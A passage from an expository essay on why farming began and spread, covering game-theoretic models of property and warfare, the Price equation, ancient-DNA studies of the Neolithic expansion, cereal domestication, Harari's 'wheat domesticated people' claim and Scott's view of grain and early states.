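| Farmers who own | 9 − 0.1 × 15 | 7.5 |

Foragers who already have private property gain by taking up farming because they fight less, but they remain worse off than sharing foragers, who never fight in the model. Real foragers quarrel over food, so this example probably overstates the loss. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* makes the related proposal that farming gave no more food but eased conflicts between individuals and the group as settlements grew.

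In *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), an earlier version of the model, farming and property could spread only together. Bowles and Choi now think that property usually came first, among settled foragers. Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas rebuilt the 2013 simulation in *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights* (2015) and searched more widely for values that would produce farming. They confirmed that property rights mattered and that farming could emerge without yielding more than foraging, although higher yields helped. According to *Analyzing the parameters that made societies likely to adopt agriculture* (2015), the result hardly depended on how easily people could dispute wild food. This weakens the case for the 2019 version, in which settled foragers move towards private property because their possessions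 become harder to dispute.

The archaeological test is weak because the model allows for so many outcomes. Australia had farmable land but no farming, which Bowles and Choi attribute to a lack of private property. Foragers in California owned boats, stores and fishing gear but did not farm. This fits another version of the model, in which foraging is still more productive than farming. A clear counterexample would be people who depended on crops but shared every harvest. Early property leaves few traces beyond houses and private stores, so archaeologists would struggle to recognise such a case.

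### Defence and prestige

Stored grain also attracts outsiders. Foragers under attack can flee into the forest, but farmers who flee must leave their houses, fields and food behind. Rowthorn and Seabright argue that farmers therefore spent more effort on defence, and that this threatened their neighbours, because weapons for defence can also be used to attack.

In one model, two equal groups divide their labour among hunting, farming and warfare, which includes guarding food as well as raiding. The group with more fighters steals more food and loses less. Each group chooses the split that gives it the most food, given what the other does.

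The table gives the change in each group's food when both groups already farm a little and a slightly better farming method appears. The changes are in units of the small gain in farm productivity.

| | B keeps the old method | B adopts the new method |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old method | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2.87, B: +2.51 |
| A adopts the new method | A: +2.51, B: −2.87 | A: −0.36, B: −0.36 |

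A group that adopts the method gains 2.51 and reduces its neighbour's payoff by 2.87, whatever the neighbour does. Both groups therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 0.36 less than if neither had. Even if they agreed not to adopt it, each would gain by breaking the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome does not depend on population growth or on anyone failing to foresee it.

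The loss occurs only if crops are much easier to steal than wild food. For example, if doubling labour raises output by about 40%, crops must be more than twice as sensitive as hunted food to a shift in military strength. Food also recovers once farming becomes productive enough. The table comes from an extreme case, in which groups devote 55% of their labour to warfare when food is at its lowest. In two milder examples they devote 22% or 33%, and the dilemma remains. A group gained by adopting the new method alone in all but a few of the nearly 373,000 combinations of values that Rowthorn and Seabright report. In the exceptions, production was almost proportional to labour.

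The walls of Jericho and a huge ditch at Banpo, a Neolithic village in central China, show that some farmers put great effort into defence, but not that most spent a fifth of their time on it. Jericho's walls also date from roughly a thousand years after people first settled there. The defensive work that matters most in the model is the hardest to measure, because guarding herds and patrolling fields leave almost no trace.

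Farming could also have helped people compete for prestige. In *The proof is in the pudding* (2009), the archaeologist Brian Hayden argues that ambitious people in well-fed forager communities held feasts to win allies and status. In his view, they grew the first crops as luxuries or to make beer, so it mattered little that these took a lot of work. The theory predicts that farming began in places with plenty of food, as it did at Abu Hureyra. But Bowles and Choi note that graves and houses there show no sign of hierarchy or growing inequality. Feasts do not require a ruling class, so this counts against only the stronger versions of the theory. Prestige is relative, so if every host works harder to outdo the others, they can all end up with more work and no more status.

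### The view that there was no puzzle

Rowthorn and Seabright think farming probably lowered living standards, but they give several reasons why the first farmers may not have been worse off. People may have accepted a poorer diet in return for safety or other benefits that leave no mark on bones. Cereals provide plenty of energy but lack some nutrients, so people could have welcomed the extra calories while their skeletons showed more signs of malnutrition. The dates are also too uncertain to tell whether poor health appeared as soon as people took up farming or only after populations had grown.

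Bowles adds in New Scientist (2011) that early farmers could have been unhealthy because they lived close to one another and to their animals, not because farming was a worse way to get food. People could not easily have foreseen this when they first planted crops.

Parents who wanted large families may also have thought farming was worth the harder work or duller diet. In *Farmers, Evolution, Property Rights*, michaelgheller quotes Stephen Shennan's argument that relying on dense, dependable plant foods led people to settle, and that they then had more children, more of whom survived.

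A little cultivation could have left a family better fed, and the signs of poor health mostly come from people who already depended on crops. These points largely remove the puzzle of why people began to farm, but they do not explain why farming then replaced foraging if it still yielded less food per hour.

### Which explanation the evidence favours

The evidence best fits early gains followed by later losses. Domestication took thousands of years, which suggests that people added farming to foraging in small steps. After farming began, populations in many regions rose and then stopped growing. This growth also helps explain why farming became more than a sideline, a question Bowles raised. If settled families had more children, the larger population would have depleted the best wild foods, and an extra hour of farming would have yielded more than an extra hour of foraging. Population growth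 would then be a cause of dependence on farming, even if it did not cause the first planting.

Skeletal evidence gives this account only limited support. In some places people became slightly taller at first and shorter later, as it predicts, but elsewhere they did not. Few cemeteries are dated precisely enough to distinguish the first farmers from their great-grandchildren.

The idea that people accepted less food for a steadier supply is plausible for foragers who settled beside their stores in strongly seasonal places, but less convincing for people who depended on crops. Enamel defects became much more common at Dickson Mounds, when they might have become rarer if maize had made the food supply steadier. Infection could also explain the increase.

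Competition between groups probably mattered more once farmers had farming neighbours and large stores to protect. It is a poor explanation for the earliest cultivation in Mexico and New Guinea, where people had not yet settled in one place.

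## How farming spread through the growth of farming groups

Theories about why people first chose to farm explain only a small part of how farming spread. Once some groups farmed, most new farmers could have been the children of farmers. In that case, farming could have replaced foraging in a region even if no one preferred farming.

### How farmers can take over a region

Suppose a region has 10,000 people, of whom 1% farm and the rest forage. The number of farmers grows by 0.5% a year and the number of foragers by 0.1%. On some scale of welfare, a farmer's life scores 7 and a forager's scores 10. Everyone farms or forages as their parents did.

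| Years | Farmers | Foragers | Farmers' share | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 9.97 |
| 500 | 1,200 | 16,300 | 7% | 9.79 |
| 1,000 | 14,700 | 26,900 | 35% | 8.94 |
| 1,500 | 177,000 | 44,300 | 80% | 7.60 |

After 1,500 years, mean welfare has fallen from nearly 10 to 7.6, although nobody has switched to farming and no forager is worse off. The number of foragers has quadrupled. The mean has fallen because most of the additional people are farmers, whose welfare is lower.

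The growth rates are invented, and the gap between them is large. If farmers grew by 0.17% a year, Downey and colleagues' rate for European farmers, and foragers by 0.04%, Zahid and colleagues' rate for North American foragers, farmers would need about 4,600 years to reach 80% of the population. Booms in any one part of Europe lasted only a few centuries, but farmers' descendants could keep increasing in number by moving to new land.

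The Price equation, named after George Price, separates this kind of change from changes in how people live. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the welfare of a group and Δz̄ is the change in mean welfare across the population. w is a group's growth relative to the average, so a group that grows twice as much as the population has a w of 2. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative if groups that grow more tend to have lower welfare. E(wΔz) is the average change in welfare within groups, weighted by each group's final size.

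The equation follows from these definitions. A group that starts with a share q of the population ends with a share qw, so the new mean is the sum of qw(z + Δz) over all groups. Subtracting the old mean, the sum of qz, leaves the two terms above, because w averages 1.

In the example, the whole population grows about 22-fold, farmers about 1,775-fold and foragers about 4.5-fold. Dividing each group's growth by the population's growth gives a w of about 80 for farmers and 0.2 for foragers. The average of w times z is 7.60 and the original mean of z is 9.97, so the covariance is −2.37. Welfare within each group stays the same, so the covariance accounts for the whole fall in mean welfare.

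If growth also used up the farmers' extra food and lowered their welfare from 7 to 6, the within-group term would be −0.8 (80% of −1), and the mean would fall to 6.8. The within-group term also includes changes in welfare when foragers convert to farming. If half the foragers' descendants had taken up farming by the end, 10% of the population would have lost 3 points each, which would lower the original result from 7.6 to 7.3.

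Some critics consider the equation empty, like a footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it makes no predictions but values it as a general definition of selection. For farming, it shows that researchers need to measure how much of the change came from growth and how much from conversion.

### Farmers from Anatolia

About 80% of later ancestry in Neolithic Europe came from Anatolian farmers. Mies and Mathieson note that the foragers' share rose over time as farming communities absorbed their neighbours. Archaeological dates show that farming advanced by about 1 km a year, which could have happened through farmers' children settling new land or foragers copying their neighbours.

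In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) used a computer simulation to estimate how much each process contributed. Simulated people move a random distance each year, have children with people nearby, and die at rates that depend on age and crowding. Markers in each person's DNA show how much of it came from the original farmers. Foragers may convert to farming, and are more likely to where farmers make up more of the local population.

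The researchers first adjusted how far people moved until farming advanced at the right speed. They then tried different rates of conversion and compared the results with DNA from 618 Neolithic Europeans, whose farmer ancestry falls by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from Anatolia. The results matched best when one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager each year. Three times as much conversion would have left less than 50% farmer ancestry across most of the map. Mating between farmers and foragers must also have been rare, at under 3%, because it would also have diluted farmer ancestry. Conversion made farming spread only about 0.5% faster.

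LaPolice and colleagues varied the map, the death rates, the routes and the age of the DNA samples, and the estimate stayed between about 0.7 and 1.3 conversions per 1,000 farmers a year. However, the estimate depends on the assumption that land could support 20 times as many farmers as foragers, which the model does not test. The model also cannot show whether foragers converted willingly.

In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) estimated the farmers' advantage from DNA instead of assuming it. They simulated farmers' spread from Anatolia into central Europe and compared the results with 67 ancient genomes. Farmers' effective population size was probably three to seven times that of foragers. Effective population size is based on genetic diversity, not a head count, so this estimate does not directly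 contradict the 20-fold figure. The two groups hardly mixed when farmers arrived, but mixed more over the following centuries.

Their model also fitted best when farmers and foragers competed for only about a fifth of their resources. Farmers may have settled land that foragers used little, which would explain how the two lived near each other for so long. This makes it unlikely that farming spread along this route mainly through rapid conquest, although local violence remains possible.

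The 20% forager ancestry could have built up from a few conversions at each stage of the advance, because converts' children grew up as farmers and multiplied too. It therefore doesn't show that a fifth of farmers were converts. Tsoupas and colleagues cite simulations in which mixing at a rate of only 5% per stage eventually produced 50% forager ancestry.

### Foragers who took up farming

In the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse, foragers took up some farming without being replaced by farmers. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, studied 112 people from this area and its surroundings. About half of the local population's ancestry still came from foragers some 3,000 years after the forager share had fallen in most of Europe. All 43 men tested from the earlier Neolithic had paternal lines typical of foragers,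 but 50 of 71 maternal lines probably came from farmers. Women from farming communities had apparently joined forager communities, perhaps bringing knowledge of crops and animals. People there grew some food but kept hunting, fishing and gathering, probably because the wetlands were rich in wild food and poorly suited to the kind of farming that had spread across central Europe.

Anatolia's farmers were mainly descendants of local foragers. *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*, a study of ancient Anatolian DNA, reports that local ancestry persisted for seven millennia, through the change from foraging to farming. The people whose descendants replaced most European foragers therefore came from a population that had itself taken up farming. *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers* makes a similar case for northern China.

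The role of migrants in spreading farming varied across North Africa. The earliest farmers in Morocco had mostly European ancestry, but local groups then quickly took up farming, according to *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant*. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025), in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, found mainly local ancestry among Neolithic people in Tunisia. People at the study's main site kept sheep or goats and some cattle, but archaeologists have found no domesticated plants there, so these foragers seem to have taken up herding without crops.

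Foragers in Argentina's Uspallata Valley also adopted crops. Institut Pasteur's *Integrative archaeogenetics reveal how Southern Andean communities adopted farming and endured crises* uses DNA from 46 people to show strong genetic continuity between foragers of about 2,200 years ago and farmers who lived more than a millennium later. The amount of maize people there ate rose and fell over time rather than steadily increasing.

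A population that adopted crops could still be replaced later. Sirak, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *Subsistence transition preceded population turnover in the eastern Colombian Andes*, identified two people from about 2,800 years ago who had entirely local forager ancestry but whose bones suggest they ate maize. Around 2,200 years ago, newcomers who relied more on crops and lived in more permanent settlements displaced the local population.

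Unchanged ancestry is weaker evidence that foragers adopted farming than it seems. According to *The genomic footprints of migration*, DNA studies can fail to detect migration between genetically similar groups. If farmers from one valley outgrew closely related foragers in the next, the DNA might look as if the foragers had taken up farming. LaPolice and colleagues add that moderate rates of conversion to farming can preserve local ancestry even when population growth drives almost all of the advance. Foragers who convert early have farming descendants, who then multiply and spread.

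### Cultural group selection

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who also linked the start of farming to the Holocene climate, developed the theory of cultural group selection. According to this theory, a practice spreads because groups that have it grow, conquer or attract imitators more than other groups do. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) reviews the theory critically but counts the replacement of foraging by farming as a clear case of competition between cultural groups.

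Selection between groups acts more easily on cultural differences than on genetic ones. When people move between groups, they bring their genes with them, and the groups become more alike genetically. But if newcomers adopt local customs, or face punishment when they don't, the groups can stay culturally different, and those differences can affect which groups survive and grow.

A practice can spread between groups by four routes:

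| Route | What happens | Do the people who take it up choose it? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Farming groups have more surviving children | No, they grow up with it | Most of Neolithic Europe |
| Conquest | Farming groups kill, expel or absorb their neighbours | Often not | The Colombian Andes, if newcomers used force |
| Migration | Outsiders join farming groups and adopt their customs | Usually | Foragers who joined European farming villages |
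| Imitation | Foragers copy farming neighbours | Usually | Morocco and the Uspallata Valley |

Foragers who joined or copied farmers presumably saw some advantage in farming, unless they were under threat. But farming could also spread as farming groups grew and conquered others, whether or not the people they displaced saw any advantage in it. This process can be slow. Smith cites an estimate that a cultural trait takes 500 years or more to spread through conflict between groups, and notes that migration and imitation can spread it faster.

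Conquest and growth are hard to separate, because larger groups tend to win fights. Farmers who armed themselves for defence, as in Rowthorn and Seabright's model, could also attack. But as Smith points out, losing groups often survive as part of the winning group. Their customs may then disappear even though they leave descendants.

### Advantages to families and to groups

Farming could have spread without any selection between groups. If farming families had more surviving children than foraging families, and those children also farmed, farmers would eventually outnumber foragers wherever they lived. The worked example assumes only these two conditions.

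Researchers can divide the covariance in the Price equation in different ways, so the equation does not settle whether farming spread through group selection. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* defines group selection as the part of the covariance that lies between groups. Suppose that half of a population farms, and that welfare is 7 for farmers and 10 for foragers. If farmers multiply by 1.2 in one generation while foragers only replace themselves, mean welfare falls by 0.14. If farmers and foragers live in separate villages, the whole fall counts as selection between groups. If every village is half farmers and half foragers, it all counts as selection within groups, even though each family has as many children as in the first case.

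By this definition, farming in Europe spread largely through group selection simply because farmers lived with other farmers. A more useful test is whether a family's success depended on what the rest of its group did. The best evidence would come from a household that farmed alone among foragers. If it still had more surviving children than its neighbours, the family benefited from farming without needing a group of farmers around it. Group customs also mattered if farming helped families only when the whole group respected private harvests or defended its fields.

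Evidence from living people is mixed. Page and colleagues found that women who farmed more tended to have more children than other women in the same society, which suggests that farming can give individuals an advantage. But two Batek men who planted rice gave up after their neighbours harvested it, so farming may not last, even with a productive crop, without customs that let planters keep their harvest.

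Early farmers could also have worked out those property rules by trial and error, without competition between groups. Smith describes the Turkish fishing village of Alanya, where overfishing became a problem in the 1970s. After about ten years of trial and error, the villagers agreed on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone. They acted out of self-interest, without copying or competing with a more successful village.

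Smith argues that evidence from present-day groups cannot separate these explanations, because they all predict that customs which help the group will be common. Evidence of how villages changed over time is more informative. Selection between groups would be the better explanation if villages kept the same customs for generations and those with secure property replaced the others, while negotiation would be more likely if villages changed their own rules as they began to farm. To tell which happened, archaeologists would need closely dated houses, stores and fields from many neighbouring villages, along with DNA to show whether the same families stayed.

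At least in Europe, farming could have spread mostly through parents who had more surviving children and taught them to farm. This explanation is simpler than selection between groups and is probably enough. Selection between groups is more plausible for customs that a single family could not maintain, such as shared defence.

### Growth can raise or lower welfare

The genetic evidence shows whose descendants became numerous, but not how well they lived. The scores of 7 and 10 in the example are assumptions. If a farmer's life scored 11 instead, farming would still spread at the same growth rates, but mean welfare would rise from 10.01 to 10.8.

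A practice can therefore spread while making life better. *Altiplano agricultural origins was a process of economic resilience, not hardship* combines bone chemistry with animal and plant remains from the Titicaca Basin in the Andes, from about 5,500 to 3,000 years ago. It finds that the food supply stayed sufficient and stable for thousands of years, which challenges the common view that people turned to farming because of shortage. This evidence concerns diet, so it does not show that welfare as a whole improved, but it is a good reason not to assume that welfare declined everywhere.

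A way of life that spreads through population growth can also do only so much harm, because people's numbers fall if hunger and disease prevent them from replacing themselves. The migrants who moved into the Uspallata Valley from nearby areas between about 800 and 600 years ago may be an example. They relied heavily on maize, and Institut Pasteur reports that their population had been shrinking for many generations and that their skeletons show signs of childhood malnutrition and infection. Maize may not have been the cause, since the climate was unstable and some of the migrants had tuberculosis, but their decline shows that depending on a crop did not guarantee growth.

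That limit applies only to harms that reduce births or survival. Tedious work, chronic pain and the loss of freedom could all lower welfare without slowing population growth. The limit also need not apply to practices that spread by imitation. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* notes that these can pass from person to person like a virus, regardless of their effect on the people who adopt them.

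## Dependence on crops and why few populations returned to foraging

Few farming populations returned to foraging, even if farming had made them worse off. Harari claims that wheat domesticated people rather than the other way around. A plainer explanation is that farming populations grew too large to live on wild food.

### How cereals came to need sowing

Wild wheat and barley scatter their grain because the ear's central stem, the rachis, turns brittle and snaps when the plant dries, as *Grain Disarticulation in Wild Wheat and Barley* describes. Mutations in the genes *BTR1* and *BTR2* prevent this. In durum wheat and its cultivated relatives, the usual mutation is the loss of two DNA letters. But Persian wheat has a 5,043-letter insertion in the same gene, according to *A pangenome of tetraploid wheat reveals the genetic architecture underlying domestication* (2026), so non-brittle wheat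 probably arose more than once.

Harvesting can favour these mutations even if nobody intends it, and in theory they could spread fast. Suppose 1% of the plants in a field keep their grain, and people harvest after the other plants have dropped half of theirs. If people sow only harvested grain, the ratio of plants that keep their grain to plants that drop it doubles every year. After ten years, plants that keep their grain make up 91% of the field.

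The real change was far slower. In *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) tracked it at el-Hemmeh in southern Jordan. They examined the scars where ears had broken, which are usually smooth if the ear shattered by itself and rough if somebody threshed it. Barley and emmer wheat there were still wild between about 9400 and 8700 BC, but mostly domesticated by 7500 to 7000 BC. In the example above, an advantage of only 0.2% a year would take about 3,400 years to raise the share from 1% to 90%. People may have weakened selection by harvesting some ears green, before any grain had fallen, or by collecting fresh seed from wild stands.

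Larger grain is a less reliable sign of domestication. At el-Hemmeh, the share of barley grains in the domesticated size range was similar before and after the ears stopped shattering. Larger grains tended to come from wetter ground, although water explained only about a quarter of the variation in size. Whitlam and colleagues also cite weed evidence that early cultivators did not till the soil every year. These cultivators therefore probably spent less time working the ground than later farmers did.

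Wild grain also stays dormant for a while after it ripens. Around the Mediterranean it ripens in early summer, and a grain that sprouted after a chance shower would die in the heat, as *Dormancy Versus Germination* (2026) explains. Dormancy delays sprouting until autumn. Farmers store grain and sow it in season, so their crops don't need this protection, and a seed that sprouts late may miss the harvest. Domestication therefore favoured grain that sprouts quickly and all at once, as *Natural variation in the evolutionarily conserved F‐box gene SDEF promotes seed dormancy* (2026) reports in rice.

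If nobody harvests a field of domesticated wheat, much of the grain stays on the stalk until the ears fall, then sprouts in crowded clumps or at the wrong time of year. Some crops do better. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that barley also grows as a weed. It can apparently persist without deliberate sowing where people keep disturbing the ground.

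### Coevolution without intent

The archaeologist David Rindos built a general theory around unintended changes of this kind. His *Symbiosis, Instability, and the Origins and Spread of Agriculture* (1980) describes domestication as the result of coevolution, in which two species each affect the other's evolution. For example, people carry fruit back to camp and drop some of the seeds on cleared, fertile ground. The more often people carry a plant's fruit, the more offspring it leaves there. People then find more of that fruit nearby and come to rely on it. Nobody has to foresee the result, and the process doesn't require people, since some ants cultivate fungi.

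According to a review of Rindos's 1984 book, *The Origins of Agriculture*, his theory's main prediction is that domestication is much older than agriculture. Rindos also thought that farming made the food supply less stable and so drove people to emigrate, which helps explain why farming spread so fast.

Many archaeologists of the 1980s and 1990s preferred to see crops as human inventions. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, recount that ideas like Rindos's returned to favour only around 2009. These ideas are still disputed. *When half is more than the whole* (2022) questions how archaeologists tell wild ears from domesticated ones, and treats larger seeds as an improvement that came after domestication. If it is right, the evidence for slow domestication is weaker. Even slow domestication would not prove that people acted without a plan,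 because they could have sown grain deliberately without knowing how this would change the plant.

Rindos called the relationship between people and crops a mutualism, which means that both species leave more offspring because of it. Lord and colleagues caution that this is hard to prove, because vitamin deficiencies and infections from livestock could have cancelled out the benefit of extra food. The growth of farming populations suggests that the benefit outweighed these harms. But mutualism concerns only fitness, so the relationship could be mutualistic even if every farmer lived worse than a forager.

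### Whether wheat domesticated people

Three popular writers have reversed the usual description of people domesticating crops, each for a different purpose. In a passage from *Sapiens* reproduced in *The Invention of Farming*, Harari writes that wheat manipulated people into clearing stones, weeding, carrying water and guarding fields. He adds that "domesticate" comes from the Latin word for house, and that people, not wheat, ended up living in houses.

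The journalist Michael Pollan takes a more cheerful view of dependence on crops. In *The Way We Live Now*, he compares a gardener planting potatoes to a bee carrying pollen, since both spread a plant's genes and get food in return. The political scientist James Scott argues in *Four Domestications* (2011) that sowing, weeding, harvesting, threshing and grinding came to organise people's days and years around the needs of their crops.

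The table compares what happened to wheat with what happened to people.

| | Wheat | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control of reproduction | People decide which grain to eat and which to sow | Harvests affect how many children survive, but wheat does not select the parents |
| Genetic change | Ears stopped shattering and seeds lost much of their dormancy, which suited farmers | Some genes related to diet and disease changed, but there is no good evidence that people evolved to grow wheat better |
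| Dependence | Fully domesticated wheat is unlikely to last long without cultivation | People can live without wheat, but large farming populations need some crop |

Formal definitions do not support the claim that wheat domesticated people. In *What is domestication?*, Purugganan (2022) defines domestication as a relationship in which one species controls another's fitness to get resources or services from it. Human traits did not evolve under that kind of control. Lord and colleagues define a domestic population as one that cannot sustain itself outside a human-made environment. They apply the term only to other species, so their definition excludes people.

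In *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, Kohl (2025) objects that their definition counts bed bugs and house sparrows as domesticated, but not racehorses or broiler chickens. Kohl prefers to define domestication as genetic change that makes a species more useful to people. For wheat to have domesticated people in this sense, genetic change would have had to make people more useful to wheat. Spengler and colleagues find few human traits that clearly evolved in response to crops, and their best example, extra amylase in saliva, helps people digest starch rather than grow crops.

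People can depend on something without being domesticated by it. Scott argues that people also depend on fire, because their guts and teeth have adapted to cooked food, and people who eat everything raw lose weight. But fire has no offspring and no fitness, so it cannot have domesticated anyone in a biological sense.

Some of Harari's claim is literally true. Wheat spread over about 870,000 square miles because people worked to grow it, and many of them came to depend on it. "Manipulated" is a metaphor, since wheat has no aims. The wordplay about houses is also misleading. People in the Fertile Crescent settled before they began growing wheat, but Harari writes that the work of growing it forced people to settle beside their fields.

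People's habits changed much more than their genes. Parents passed farming on to a growing number of children, which can explain how a population came to depend on wheat without assuming that wheat controlled people.

### How many people would have to go

Harari estimates in an interview with Michigan Public that most peasants got perhaps 90% of their calories from a single food. That may be true of later peasants, but many early cultivators still lived largely on wild food, so giving up crops would have been a much smaller change for them.

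Suppose a valley of 100 km² feeds 500 farmers but could feed at most 50 foragers. A few families could stop farming and live on wild food, but the whole valley could do so only if nine in ten people left, died or had no descendants. Harari makes the same argument with a village that ploughing has enlarged from 100 people to 110, and asks which ten would volunteer to starve so that the rest could go back.

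If land feeds R times as many farmers as foragers, a farming population that returned to foraging would have to shrink by a share of 1 − 1/R. The table shows this share, calculated from estimates in earlier research.

| Estimate | Farmers per forager | Share who would have to go | Number remaining out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 90% | 50 |
| Diamond | About 100 | 99% | 5 |
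| LaPolice and colleagues | 20 | 95% | 25 |
| Tsoupas and colleagues | 3 to 7 | 67% to 86% | 71 to 167 |

The last two estimates come from computer models and are uncertain, but even the lowest figure implies that the farming population would have to fall by two-thirds.

The starting figure of 50 foragers is high. Diamond estimates that foragers rarely exceeded one person per ten square miles, and his figures would give the valley about 4 foragers and nearly 390 farmers. Bowles and Choi's figure of 60 km² for a family of five gives 8 foragers. Fifty might be possible somewhere unusually rich, such as along a river full of salmon. The foragers of the Pacific Northwest had such rivers, and Scott thinks no other foragers lived as densely.

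The population could have shrunk slowly without anyone having to starve. If each couple raised an average of 1.5 children to adulthood instead of two, numbers would fall by a quarter in each generation and reach a tenth of their original size after eight generations, or about 200 years. But parents would have had to raise fewer children for the sake of a way of life that only their distant descendants could fully take up.

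People could also have returned partly to foraging. If a valley's wild food can feed 50 people, it can supply 10% of what 500 farmers eat. If half the farmers died, it could supply 20% of what the survivors eat, so they could forage for a larger share of their food but would still need crops for most of it. If only 100 people remained, wild food could supply half.

### Neighbours, fields and lost skills

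If a village had shrunk until it could live by foraging, its farming neighbours would have kept growing and could have settled the land it no longer farmed. With a tenth of its former population, the village would have struggled to stop them. No single village could therefore safely return to foraging before its neighbours did, even if everyone in the region would have been better off with fewer people and more wild food.

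Farming also took less work to continue than to start, because the fields were already cleared. In an invented example, foraging yields 1,100 kilocalories an hour, while farming yields 900 if a person first has to clear a field and 1,200 if the field is ready. Foraging is then the better choice until someone clears the land, after which anyone who inherits the field does better to keep farming. Houses, granaries and irrigation ditches would have had a similar effect.

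Wild food could also become scarcer after people began to farm. Fields replaced wild plants, and growing villages hunted the nearby game more heavily. In the Levant, over-hunting seems to have begun even before farming. Wild plants would eventually have returned to abandoned fields, but not soon enough to feed a family that had just given up its crops.

Harari adds that farming changed society over so many generations that nobody remembered living differently. This is more convincing for later peasants than for the first farmers. Scott notes that farming supplemented foraging for several thousand years, so people would have kept their knowledge of wild plants and game. A community that stopped using those skills would have struggled to recover them, since hunting and fishing can take years to learn. Later, early states also had reasons to keep farmers on the land.

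### Populations that gave up crops

Before farming, people could abandon settled life fairly easily. Lord and colleagues describe how house mice in the Levant displaced a wild species when Natufian foragers settled down, and how the wild species returned when people became more mobile again. The foragers at Ohalo II who grew wild cereals 23,000 years ago also stopped growing them. They did not have to shrink their population first, because they had never come to depend on crops.

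Neolithic Britain is the best-documented case of a large population turning away from cereals. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, Stevens and Fuller (2012) used more than 700 radiocarbon dates from crops and edible wild plants. They concluded that cereal farming arrived in about 4000 BC but did not last. Between 3300 and 1500 BC people lived mainly by herding, and cereal farming revived strongly only in the Middle Bronze Age. The population fell as cereal farming declined, and Stevens and Fuller suspect that climate started the decline in farming.

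Bishop tested this account against crop remains from Scotland in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*. Bishop argues that the importance of cereals probably varied from place to place, and warns against applying one model to all of the British Isles. In their reply, Stevens and Fuller argue that climate shocks disrupted farming, but that people on the islands and the mainland responded differently. Cereals seem to have declined in much of Britain, but not everywhere. Even where cereals disappeared, people kept their livestock, so they changed how they farmed rather than returning to foraging.

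The Pitted Ware people of Scandinavia lived by hunting seals and fishing from about 3400 BC, in a region where others had already farmed. Ancient DNA has shown that most of their ancestry came from foragers, although they also had some farming ancestors. Some archaeologists had thought they were farmers who had gone back to foraging, but they are better evidence that foragers could keep their way of life on coasts rich in wild food.

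Some farmers on the American Plains became hunters. The Cheyenne lived in villages and grew maize in the 18th century, before they took to hunting bison on horseback. The herds were enormous, and horses made them much easier to follow and kill. But the hunters still used what farming societies produced. Their horses descended from animals that Europeans had brought to the continent, and they traded for maize with farming villages.

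Scott reports that many Native American groups turned to hunting and gathering after European epidemics killed much of the population. After the Black Death, survivors in some places also gave up intensive farming for slash-and-burn, which means burning a patch of vegetation, planting crops there for a while and then moving on. Scott takes this as evidence that people farm intensively only when their numbers force them to. That is plausible, but some of the Native American survivors may have been fleeing disease or colonists rather than choosing easier work.

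The groups that gave up crops had more wild food per person than most farmers did, because they were few, had lost many people, or could reach a rich new supply. Many early farmers still had that much wild food. Scott thinks people moved back and forth between foraging and farming for thousands of years, until they came to depend on a few staple crops in permanent fields. After that, a whole region could return to foraging only if most of its people died or left, or if birth rates stayed low for generations. Scott puts the world's population before farming at about four million. It is now about 2,000 times as large, so humanity could not return to foraging without losing nearly everyone.

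## Storable grain, inequality and early states

States arose thousands of years after farming began, and many farmers eventually lost part of their harvest, their labour or their freedom to rulers. Popular accounts often blame farming for these losses as well as for hunger and disease. The time gap helps to separate the harm done by farming from that done by rulers.

### Why grain is easy to tax

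The cereals in a field ripen above ground and at about the same time, so a tax collector who arrives at harvest can judge the size of the crop and take a fixed share. Dry grain keeps well and holds a lot of energy for its weight. Farmers also have to store it to eat until the next harvest, so a collector who comes late can still find it in the granary. Cassava, a tropical root, is much harder to tax because farmers can leave it in the ground until they want to eat it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, which makes them heavy to carry.

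Scott bases a theory of the early state on these differences in *Against the Grain* (2017). In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he asks why history has no lentil, chickpea, yam or potato states, although people in the Middle East had domesticated lentils and chickpeas as well as cereals. He argues that many legumes are hard to tax because they keep producing pods for weeks. A tax collector who comes early finds most of the crop unripe, and one who comes late finds that the farmer has already eaten or hidden it.

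Early states also needed workers, and people could often leave. Scott argues that rulers therefore took captives in war, forced their subjects to work and tried to stop them from running away. He thinks city walls kept taxpayers in as well as raiders out. Officials used writing to keep track of people, fields and rations. If life in these states was as bad as Scott believes, many people may have been better off when a state collapsed.

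According to Slate Star Codex's summary, Scott says that intensive grain farming suited the state rather than the cultivator. The state's interest can't be why people first grew cereals, since Scott puts about 4,000 years between the key domestications and the first economies based on them. Farmers also had their own reasons to prefer cereals, which yield more calories per hectare than roots and tubers on most of the world's farmland, at least by modern estimates.

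The evidence that early states used forced labour is better than the evidence that they built walls to keep people in. Mesopotamian records list captives and workers on rations, though most of these records come from palaces and temples and so overrepresent the people those institutions controlled. The remains of a wall rarely show whether it was meant to keep people in or out. The walls of Jericho are thousands of years older than any state, so they cannot have been built to stop taxpayers from leaving.

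### How taxes can create a surplus

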